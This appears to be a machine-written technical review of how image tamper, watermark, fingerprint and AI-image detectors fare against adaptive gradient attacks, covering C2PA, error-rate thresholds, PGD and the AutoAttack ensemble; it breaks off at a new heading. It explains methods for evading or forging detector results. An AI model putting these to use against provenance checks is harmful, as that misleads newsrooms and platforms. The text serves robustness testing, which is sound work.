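# Robustness of Image Tamper and Provenance Detectors under Adaptive Gradient-Based Attacks

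## What do tamper and provenance detectors decide, and how is their success measured?

Image forensics is the study of whether anyone has altered a picture and where it came from. News desks, social media platforms and investigators use software to help answer these questions. Some programs mark the edited regions of a photograph. Others look up the original in a database of trusted images, read a hidden mark in the pixels, or estimate from the pixels alone whether a generative AI model made the picture. Most recent programs are neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are images that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives the wrong output, and people usually don't notice the change. A detector's success rate on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to its success rate against someone who knows how it works.

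### Signed metadata and why it goes missing

The most direct way to record where an image came from is to write it into the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for this called Content Credentials. Version 2.3 (C2PA, 2026) specifies a manifest, a block of data that a camera or editing program attaches to the image. The manifest contains assertions (such as which camera took the picture or which edits followed), a claim that lists them, and the signer's digital signature on the claim. One assertion is a "hard binding", a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes. The signature fails if anyone alters the claim, and the hash no longer matches if anyone alters the hashed bytes. As *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out, this check is exact rather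 than statistical, so the error rates that matter for every other method here have no real counterpart in it, though a valid signature does not prove that the signer told the truth.

The manifest is stored in the file alongside the picture, so it can be lost when the picture is copied. A screenshot copies only the pixels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* explains that a platform's software may also drop the manifest when it shrinks or recompresses an upload, for instance because it does not yet support the standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts most upload paths among the places where credentials disappear. Even if the manifest survives, its hash no longer matches the file, because re-encoding changes the bytes while the picture looks the same. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of anything. NSA's *Content Credentials*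 (2025), a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, warns against distrusting an image merely because it has no manifest.

Two informal tests give some idea of how the chain works in practice. Indicator, an online publication, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 posts. The Washington Post tried an AI-generated video on eight platforms, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, and only YouTube added a warning, inside the clip's description. Both tests counted visible labels, but a platform can keep the manifest without showing a label, so neither test measures how often platforms strip manifests.

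C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and find it again from the pixels, using either a fingerprint or an invisible watermark. A fingerprint, or perceptual hash, is a short code that software computes from the image's content, so that near copies get the same or nearly the same code. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that software writes into the pixels in advance, and it can carry the manifest's identifier. C2PA calls both "soft bindings" and forbids using either in place of the hard binding. When a fingerprint or watermark is the only way to find the manifest, recovery is only as reliable as that detector.

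### Four families of detector

In fingerprint matching, a model converts the query and every trusted image into codes, then returns the trusted image whose code is closest to the query's. *ARIA*, by Andriushchenko, Li and colleagues, tests this on PSBattles, a collection that pairs original photographs with manipulated versions, after hiding the originals among two million stock images. A fingerprint model by Black and colleagues ranked the right original first for 80.1% of the manipulated pictures. Black and colleagues want this match and pass the pair to a second network, a comparator, which classes the query as a benign copy, an edited copy or a different picture and draws a coarse heatmap of the edits. Nguyen and colleagues built OSCAR-Net to match only copies that have gone through benign transformations such as resizing or compression, so it fails if it matches a copy with an editorial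 change such as a swapped face.

Watermark detection requires someone to embed a mark before the image circulates. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) marked 500 synthetic images with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in each image. A decoder reads 256 bits from any image, and the researchers count the watermark as present if more than 75% of them match the embedded string.

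A tamper localiser outputs a map that scores how likely each pixel is to have been edited. *GenPTW* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides localisers into passive ones, which search an unprepared image for inconsistencies in noise, lighting or compression, and proactive ones, which embed a pattern beforehand and locate edits by the damage to it. GenPTW itself is proactive and uses a single watermark for both provenance and localisation. Its decoder recovers a message that identifies the source, and a second branch of the network produces a mask of the altered region.

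Detectors of AI-generated images have the least information to work with. For example, Nemecek and colleagues made 500 images with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and turned off its built-in watermark so that it would not interfere with their own, Pixel Seal. If one of those images had been posted online before Pixel Seal marked it, it would have had no watermark, no manifest and no original in any database. A detector could only have looked for the statistical traces that generators leave in pixels. Some detectors decide only whether an image was generated. Others also name the model that made it, and naming the wrong model counts as an error even when the detector is right that the image was generated.

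### Positives, evasion and forgery

A tamper detector flags altered images, so a positive result counts against the image. A provenance detector responds to images it recognises, and the meaning of a positive result depends on what the mark or database entry stands for, such as a photographer's original or an AI company's output. Attackers may want to cause evasion, where a detector misses an image it should flag or match, or forgery, where it accepts a false mark, match or origin. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction between "removal" and "misattribution".

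| Detector | A positive | Evasion | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, edits tolerated | The right original comes back | A copy finds no match, or an irrelevant one | An unrelated picture matches a trusted original |
| Fingerprint, edits refused | A benign copy matches its original | A benign copy finds no match | An edited picture matches and inherits the original's history |
| Watermark | The decoder recovers the mark | A marked picture passes as unmarked | A picture carries a mark that its supposed source never gave it |
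| Tamper localiser | Pixels show up as edited | The edit stays off the map | The map covers an area that nobody touched |
| AI-image detector | The picture counts as generated, or as one model's work | A generated picture passes as a photograph | A photograph counts as generated, or the wrong model gets the blame |

Evasion mostly leaves people without an answer, while forgery gives them a wrong answer that carries the system's authority. Which is worse depends on the use. When platforms match fingerprints to find known illegal images, each miss lets an image keep circulating. In a news archive, a false match does more damage because it attaches the genuine photograph's date, place and photographer to a doctored one. Forged alarms also hurt honest people. Andriushchenko and colleagues could steer the comparator's heatmap towards a corner they chose, and they note that such a map might lead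 a user to distrust an untouched original. Young and colleagues call attacks of this sort "reversal", meaning that they make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

### Rates and thresholds

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of images that trigger the detector among those that should, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share that trigger it among those that should not. Both depend on a threshold, because nearly every detector computes a number (a distance between two fingerprints, a count of matching bits, or a probability) and compares it with that threshold. A more lenient threshold raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR.

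A ten-bit watermark shows how much the choice of threshold can affect the false positive rate (FPR). An image generator embeds the same ten-bit string in all its pictures, and a decoder reads ten bits from any image and counts how many match that string. Suppose that on an unmarked image each decoded bit matches with probability one half, independently of the rest. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1024 equally likely strings, one matches in all ten places and ten more match in exactly nine. The FPR is therefore 1/1024, or 0.098%, if the detector requires all ten bits to match, and 11/1024, or 1.07%, if it requires at least nine.

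If an attack flips one bit in every marked image, nine bits still agree, so the TPR stays at 100% at the looser threshold but drops to zero at the strict one. Researchers usually report "TPR at a fixed FPR", meaning they choose the threshold so that the FPR stays at or below a stated level and then measure the TPR. With this watermark, a paper that fixes the FPR at 1% has to use the strict threshold, because the looser one has an FPR of 1.07%, and would report that the attack always succeeds, while a paper that fixes it at 2% would report that the attack never does.

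The looser threshold wrongly flags about 10,700 of a million unmarked uploads, compared with about 980 for the strict one. If the platform also receives a thousand marked images and catches them all, only about one flag in twelve is correct at the looser threshold, compared with about half at the strict one.

Longer strings ease the conflict. For the 256 bits of Pixel Seal, the same coin-flip calculation puts the chance of 75% agreement at roughly one in 10¹⁶, and an attacker has to corrupt about 64 bits to push a marked image below the threshold. Nemecek and colleagues set their threshold at the midpoint between chance and perfect recovery rather than deriving it from a target FPR. If coin flips are a fair model, a threshold of 167 matching bits, or about 65%, would already keep accidental hits below one in a million, and it would detect some watermarks that their rule counts as absent.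 Before trusting an FPR that small, somebody has to check on a great many unmarked photographs whether real decoders behave like coin flips.

A false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that an ordinary unmarked image matches by accident. Resistance to forgery has to be measured separately, using attacks that deliberately steer an image towards a match.

Fingerprint studies often leave out the FPR. They usually report top-1 recall, the share of queries for which the search returns the right original first. Andriushchenko and colleagues compute it on the assumption that the database holds the original of every query. Because the search returns the nearest entry for any query, this recall does not show how often a picture from outside the database would get a false match. OSCAR-Net has to reject edited copies, so it needs two figures. Before any attack, it scored 66.35% on top-1 recall for benign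 copies and 81.05% on "inverse recall", the corresponding measure for edited copies.

Localisers decide whether each pixel was edited, and their success is commonly summarised by F1 or AUC. F1 combines the share of marked pixels that were really edited with the share of edited pixels that the tool marked, and it reaches 1 when the map is perfect. AUC is the probability that an edited pixel gets a higher score than an untouched one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. Gan and colleagues tested four passive tools on photographs in which Stable Diffusion had repainted a region, and found F1 scores between 0.148 and 0.215. One of the four, MVSS-Net, had an AUC of 0.491. EditGuard, a proactive method that marks photographs before they are edited, reached an F1 of 0.964 in the same test. Marking the photographs beforehand gave EditGuard an advantage, and the researchers were themselves promoting a proactive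 method. The passive tools also did better on splicing, where someone pastes in part of another picture. The F1 of the best of them, IML-ViT, rose from 0.215 to 0.469.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker with no limits can defeat any detector by swapping the picture for another one. Tests therefore set a budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure. One such measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any one pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues use 8/255 for their main tests because it is the most common size in the literature.

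The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change but not how the attacker distributes it across the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows the attacker to change a single value from black to white, or to change every value by about two thirds of a step. Changing every value by the full eight steps gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. The two budgets are therefore hard to compare, and a detector can withstand attacks under one and fail under the other.

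Other measures are meant to reflect how the change affects the picture's appearance. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts the average squared change into decibels, with higher values for closer images; changing every value by eight steps gives about 30 dB. For images of the same size, PSNR is the ℓ2 norm on a different scale. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features a neural network extracts from the two pictures, and lower values mean they are more alike. Gan and colleagues add LPIPS to the plain pixel error when they train their watermark because they say it follows human perception better. The choice of measure matters a good deal for watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues describe the winning entry in a watermark-removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, which used a generative model to redraw each picture. Redrawing can shift many pixel values by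 far more than eight steps while the picture still looks much the same, so a test with a small ℓ∞ budget excludes this attack.

Within the budget, a gradient-based attack proceeds in small steps. The attacker calculates how the detector's output would respond to a small change in each pixel value (the gradient), moves every value in the helpful direction, cuts back whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats. Andriushchenko and colleagues took 50 steps per image. Write φ for the fingerprint model, x₀ for the original, x for the copy in circulation and δ for the attacker's change. Evasion then means

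maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x₀)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

and to forge a match with x₀ the attacker minimises the same distance. The researchers saved each result as a JPEG file before they tested it. Many earlier studies had evaluated images with pixel values that no ordinary file can store, so part of their attacks might have vanished on saving. AutoAttack, a widely used test, runs an ensemble of four attacks that need no tuning and keeps the worst result on each image.

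### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's full code and weights and can compute its gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the detector's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the image against a different model that they do have, then tries it on the real target in the hope that both models share a weakness. Testers who want to estimate the worst case usually assume white-box access, because it allows an adaptive attack, which they design against the particular detector and all its defences.

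Andriushchenko and colleagues defend the assumption that attackers have white-box access, even though companies seldom publish their detectors. As they describe C2PA's plan, the user's own device computes the fingerprint to protect privacy, and anyone can take apart software that runs on their own device. They also object to any security that depends on keeping the model secret.

A tester's access to a watermark decoder depends on how its owner distributes it. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as a company's staff can read, restricted ones, which trusted partners license, and public ones. Their public category includes both open-source algorithms, which give a tester white-box access, and closed decoders that anyone may query, which give black-box access. Black-box access is becoming more common because of legislation. According to Young and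 colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers to offer the public a detection tool from August 2026. An attacker can use any such tool as an oracle, submitting altered images until the answer changes. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens a decoder to everyone.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train the detector on attacked images. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights θ to make its average error L small on a set of pictures. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that loop:

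minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ].

For each batch of images, the training program first searches for the changes within the budget that most increase the current model's error, then updates the weights to reduce the error on those altered images. This trains the model against one kind of attack at one budget, so testers have to measure whether its resistance extends to other kinds.

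Adversarial training takes longer and can reduce accuracy. In the fingerprint models of Andriushchenko and colleagues, an inner attack of two steps made training 1.9 times slower, and three steps made it 2.3 times slower. Without an attack, their undefended model ranked the correct original first for 97.8% of benignly distorted queries, compared with 94.2% for the model trained at 8/255. On edited photographs, also without an attack, adversarial training raised recall slightly, from 88.6% to 90.4%. A single attack step per batch would have been faster, but the models they trained that way were unstable, a problem already known from image classifiers.

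## How does an ensemble of parameter-free attacks work?

Researchers built AutoAttack to test image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "lorry". A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The usual measure of its resistance to attack is robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly after an attack. The equivalent for a detector is the TPR on attacked images. A weak attack changes few predictions, so both measures stay high even if the model is fragile.

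### Projected gradient descent

The repeated small steps that the previous section described are known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that rises as the model gets closer to a mistake, and tries to

maximise L(x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, with every pixel value between 0 and 1,

where x₀ is the original image. One step of PGD is

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ) ).

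The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient ∇L, so every pixel value moves up or down by the step size η. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by moving some values less than others. The projection P brings the result back within the budget and the range from black to white.

A linear detector shows how the attack budget ε affects detection. Suppose the detector multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that the absolute values of the weights add up to 100 (‖w‖₁ = 100). The attacker does best by lowering every value with a positive weight by ε and raising every value with a negative weight by ε. This lowers the score by 100ε, or slightly less if some pixels are already black or white. If an image scores 2 points above the threshold,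 a budget of 4/255 lowers its score by 1.57 and the detector still flags it. A budget of 8/255 lowers the score by 3.14 and the detector misses it. The detector starts to miss the image at a budget of 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5.1/255. If every image in a test set had this margin, the measured TPR would be 100% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

The same detector can pass the test at 8/255 if the tester chooses a poor step size. With 50 steps of 0.1/255, no pixel value can move more than 5/255, so the score falls by only 1.96 and the detector still flags the image. Steps of 0.2/255 would have reached the limit after 40 iterations and evaded the detector. Large steps do no harm on a linear model, because the projection stops them at the best point, but on a neural network, whose loss is curved, they can jump back and forth over the region where the loss is highest.

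Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried seven fixed step sizes, for 1,000 iterations each, on robust classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels). The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at very small step sizes, which gave no better results. The number of iterations, which papers often cite as a sign of a thorough test, is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. In a wider comparison, the best version of PGD also differed between models, so a step size that worked in one paper may fail on a new defence.

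### How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, asks the user only for the number of iterations. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early search has room to explore and the checks become more frequent later. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

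- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

At the first checkpoint, for example, APGD keeps its step size if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. Whenever it halves the step, it returns to the best image found so far, since a finer search makes most sense there. Each update carries over a quarter of the previous move (momentum), which steadies the search while the steps are large. These constants are parameters too, but the attack is called "parameter-free" because Croce and Hein fixed them once and used them for every model.

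On average, APGD is modestly stronger than PGD. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes) on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the most common loss, the best single version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD left 54.00%. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. It lost mainly on models where the very large step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that the defences in those models make the gradient misleading, which favours huge steps because they make the attack behave almost like a random search.

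### Two losses

The most common loss is cross-entropy. If z₁, z₂, … are the logits and y is the correct class, the classifier's probability for y is p_y = e^(z_y) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as p_y, the probability assigned to the correct class, approaches 1. For example, if a model gives three classes logits of 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct, p_y is about 0.88 and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged but brings p_y within about e⁻²⁰⁰ of 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD has no direction to move in. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the attack lacks useful gradients even though adversarial examples still exist close to the input.

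The effect occurs in published models. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, so PGD was almost completely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change any decision, made the attack far more effective.

Their remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Write z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ for the logits in descending order. Then

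DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the denominator cancels the scale. The loss is −2/5 = −0.4 for logits of 10, 8 and 5, and −200/500 = −0.4 for logits of 1000, 800 and 500. It lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive when it is wrong. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator, so it changes with the scale. On individual models, this older loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

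AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ).

The ensemble runs its targeted attack against each of the nine wrong classes that scored highest on the original image. The attack's loss formula needs a fourth-highest logit, which a yes-or-no detector doesn't have. This is one reason the ensemble can't be used on detectors without changes.

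### FAB: the smallest change that works

APGD looks for any adversarial example within the budget. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced, looks for the closest one. At the current image it replaces the network with a linear approximation, which turns the boundary between the correct class c and a rival class l into a flat surface. Under the ℓ∞ norm the distance to that surface is

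|f_l − f_c| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_c‖₁,

where f_l and f_c are the two classes' scores. The linear detector above gives the simplest case: a margin of 2 divided by a weight sum of 100 is 0.02, the tipping point.

FAB then moves to the flat surface. Moving straight there from the current image would tend to drift away from the original, so FAB finds the points on the surface nearest to each image and moves to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly to cross the surface. Once the network misclassifies the result, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. It keeps the adversarial image closest to the original that it has found. At the end, three quick interpolation steps bring that image closer to the true boundary.

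This procedure has no step size. Croce and Hein also prove that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves FAB's output unchanged, so inflating a model's logits doesn't weaken the attack. A single run gives results for every budget ε, because the model fails on an image at any ε larger than the distance FAB found for that image. FAB still relies on gradients, though, which can be misleading when a model's output changes abruptly.

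### Square Attack: no gradients at all

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack that needs only the model's scores. It uses random search, which tries a random change and keeps it only if it helps. In the ℓ∞ version, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel by the full budget, ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets each of its colour channels to the original value plus or minus ε, and queries the model for new scores. It keeps the square if the correct class's score has fallen relative to the highest other score.

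The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries and starts with squares that cover 80% of the image, halving that share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the first squares are 29 pixels wide and the last are 4. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares partly because convolutional networks scan an image with small square filters. The search doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. When gradients aren't masked, Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four attacks.

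### Scoring each image by its worst result

AutoAttack consists of one run of APGD with the cross-entropy loss, nine runs of APGD with the targeted DLR loss, nine targeted FAB runs and one run of Square Attack. Each of the nineteen gradient-based runs gets 100 iterations. An image counts as robust only if every run fails on it. In the standard mode, each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed on, which saves time without changing the score.

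This scoring can give a much lower figure than any single attack. Suppose a detector flags ten generated images before any attack. Attack A makes it miss images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B makes it miss images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack alone leaves a TPR of 70%, but together they beat the detector on five images, so the joint TPR is 50%. The joint TPR would be 70% if both attacks had succeeded on the same three images, and 40% if they had succeeded on entirely different ones. The joint figure fits an attacker with white-box access, who can check every result and use whichever attack worked. The average of the two attacks, 70%, fits an attacker who picks one method for all images and never checks the outcome.

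The figures below are robust accuracies, in per cent, from Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Level-set control (Atzmon and colleagues) | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
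| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |

The level-set model has the vanishing gradient, and a tester who used only cross-entropy would have rated it the most robust in the table by a wide margin. The k-winners-take-all design makes the network's output discontinuous, so FAB found no adversarial examples and its 79.28% is just the model's ordinary accuracy, whereas Square Attack found many. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy on 500 images dropped further, to 8.0%. In the last row, FAB and APGD with the DLR loss each leave about 29% robust accuracy, but they succeed on partly different images, so the joint figure is another two points lower.

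### What happened to published robustness figures

Croce and Hein collected more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading machine learning conferences, and ran AutoAttack with the same settings on all of them. For 49 models without a random component, they could compare the result with the robust accuracy in the original paper. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of these models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. One MNIST defence had a reported robust accuracy of 64.25%, which AutoAttack reduced to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the original paper reported 52.81%. The original figure came from 180 restarts of PGD with 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

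Some of the original figures came from a subset of the test images, so differences of a point or so may mean little, but that can't explain the large differences. These were concentrated among newer methods. Plain adversarial training lost 3 points, while several newer methods that had claimed to surpass it turned out to be much weaker.

For defences that randomise their computation, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and left out FAB, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random fluctuation can make the attack fail. In all nine of these evaluations, they measured lower robust accuracy than had been published, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

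Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper bound, since a better attack could fool the model on more images. One MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested had a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget could alter its answer, for 93.32% of images. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so no attack could have lowered that figure by more than 0.64 points. Few models have a certificate this tight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but they don't claim that it finds every weakness.

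### Are the changes too easy to spot?

AutoAttack's critics point out that its changes leave a detectable trace in the image's statistics. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) used a Fourier transform to split each image into its spatial frequencies, from broad gradations to fine grain, and trained a simple classifier to tell attacked images from clean ones by the strength of each frequency. The table gives the results for the version that uses only the image, and "missed" means that the detector classified an attacked image as clean.

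| Budget | CIFAR-10: attack succeeds | CIFAR-10: missed | ImageNet: attack succeeds | ImageNet: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 100% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 99.9% | 43.7% |

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since a simple filter would stop it in practice. On CIFAR-10, the filter missed none of AutoAttack's images but missed 53% of those from DeepFool, an older relative of FAB that looks for small changes. On ImageNet photographs, the filter missed 11.0% of AutoAttack's images when they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and 4.3% at 64 by 64. They argue that results on tiny images may therefore not carry over to practical applications.

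The target networks had no defence, so nearly any attack would have succeeded with a fraction of the budget. On ImageNet, AutoAttack still succeeded on 99.9% of images at 1/255, where the filter missed 43.7%. An attacker trying to avoid the filter would use the smaller budget. The filter was also trained on AutoAttack images, and nobody attacked the filter itself. A fair test would need an adaptive attack on the classifier and the filter together. Lorenz and colleagues leave open whether their detectors would generalise to new attacks.

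The filter also flags clean images. In the 2021 tests the ImageNet filter had an F1 score of 0.871 at 8/255. If the test set contained as many clean images as attacked ones, that score and the miss rate imply that the filter flagged about 29% of the clean images. On the same assumption, at 1/255 it flagged about 56% of attacked images and 55% of clean ones, which is barely better than guessing. The version that also reads the target network's internal signals did better at 8/255, with an implied false positive rate of about 5%. Even the lower rate would cause trouble on a platform where almost every upload is clean.

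The attacks in the ensemble also differ in how easy they are to detect. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a simpler version of the filter reached an F1 of 0.94 on the cross-entropy attack but only 0.60 on FAB and 0.64 on Square Attack. FAB is hard to detect because it stops at the smallest change that works.

The criticism is valid as a warning about what a single budget represents. AutoAttack tests whether an adversarial example exists within ε, but the tester chooses ε. A budget that makes sense for a 32-pixel thumbnail may be far too large for a press photograph. A common reference budget for ImageNet is now 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 value.

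### One budget, four attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε instead of the accuracy at a single budget. They built ensembles of attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest successful change, and compared 30 robust models. When they varied the budget for AutoAttack under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ fell into the bottom half under each of the other three norms they tried.

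Scionis and colleagues also checked how close AutoAttack comes to the worst case, using 13 models that were not used to design the new ensembles. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points on average. Under ℓ2, the new ensembles left robust accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did on average, and on one ImageNet model they lowered it from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack's ℓ∞ figures therefore seem reliable for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, while its ℓ2 figures may be a few points too high. The new ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so they can't fairly test a defence that hides its gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. Square Attack is still useful for testing such models.

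In 2025 and 2026, AutoAttack has remained the usual robustness test for classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks its entries by AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the leaderboard's standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its appeal to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. That study ran it on 1,024 validation images at several ℓ∞ budgets, which partly addresses the complaint about single budgets. Other groups use it alongside further tests. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of a newer network component, used the official AutoAttack code and a separate Carlini–Wagner attack.

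Some researchers shorten or replace the ensemble because running it in full takes a lot of compute. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models with PGD and a one-step attack, and reached very similar conclusions when they compared the results with AutoAttack's. That supports using these faster attacks to compare many models at once, though a single model with masked gradients could still appear more robust than it is.

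*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and ran APGD for 40 steps instead of 100. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's, a small error for models that the full ensemble had already tested. This shortened test is riskier for a new defence, since FAB was the strongest of the four attacks on the level-set and bilateral models in the table above.

An attack's strength also depends on its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared implementations of the same attacks with a tool called AttackBench. APGD was at or near the best result in its original code and in the AdvLib library, but much weaker in the ART library. Some other implementations crashed or could not set a separate ε for each image. A paper that reports "robust accuracy under APGD" therefore needs to state which implementation it used.

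## How must an attack be adapted to a detector, and how can a weak test be recognised?

AutoAttack's fixed settings suit classifiers. It counts an attack as successful when the class label changes, and its losses compare the logits of several classes. An image detector may instead return a single score, a string of bits, an embedding (a list of numbers that a fingerprint model computes from a picture) or a map of scores. The tester then has to write a new loss and a new success test, and sometimes change the order in which the ensemble runs its attacks.

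### Where the formulas break

The DLR loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, but a detector with two outputs, "generated" and "real", has no third logit. Using the second-highest logit instead makes the numerator and denominator the same size. The loss is then always −1 when the detector is right and +1 when it is wrong, so its gradient is zero and gives APGD no direction for changing the image.

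The targeted loss would have a similar problem if its denominator used only the third-highest logit, because it would stay at −1 whenever the target class ranked third. Croce and Hein therefore average the third and fourth logits, so targeted DLR needs at least four classes. Running it against nine different target classes requires at least ten.

The rest of the ensemble is easier to adapt. A two-output detector's decision depends only on the difference s between its logits, so the attacker can minimise s directly. An ℓ∞ step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying s by 1,000 does not change the step, and the scaling problem that DLR was meant to solve does not arise. FAB needs only the distance to a boundary, which for a threshold τ is approximately |s − τ| / ‖∇s‖₁. Square Attack can keep any square that lowers s.

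A detector that attributes an image to one of ten generators is an ordinary classifier, so standard AutoAttack runs on it unchanged. The tester should still count evasion and wrong attribution separately.

### An objective for each kind of output

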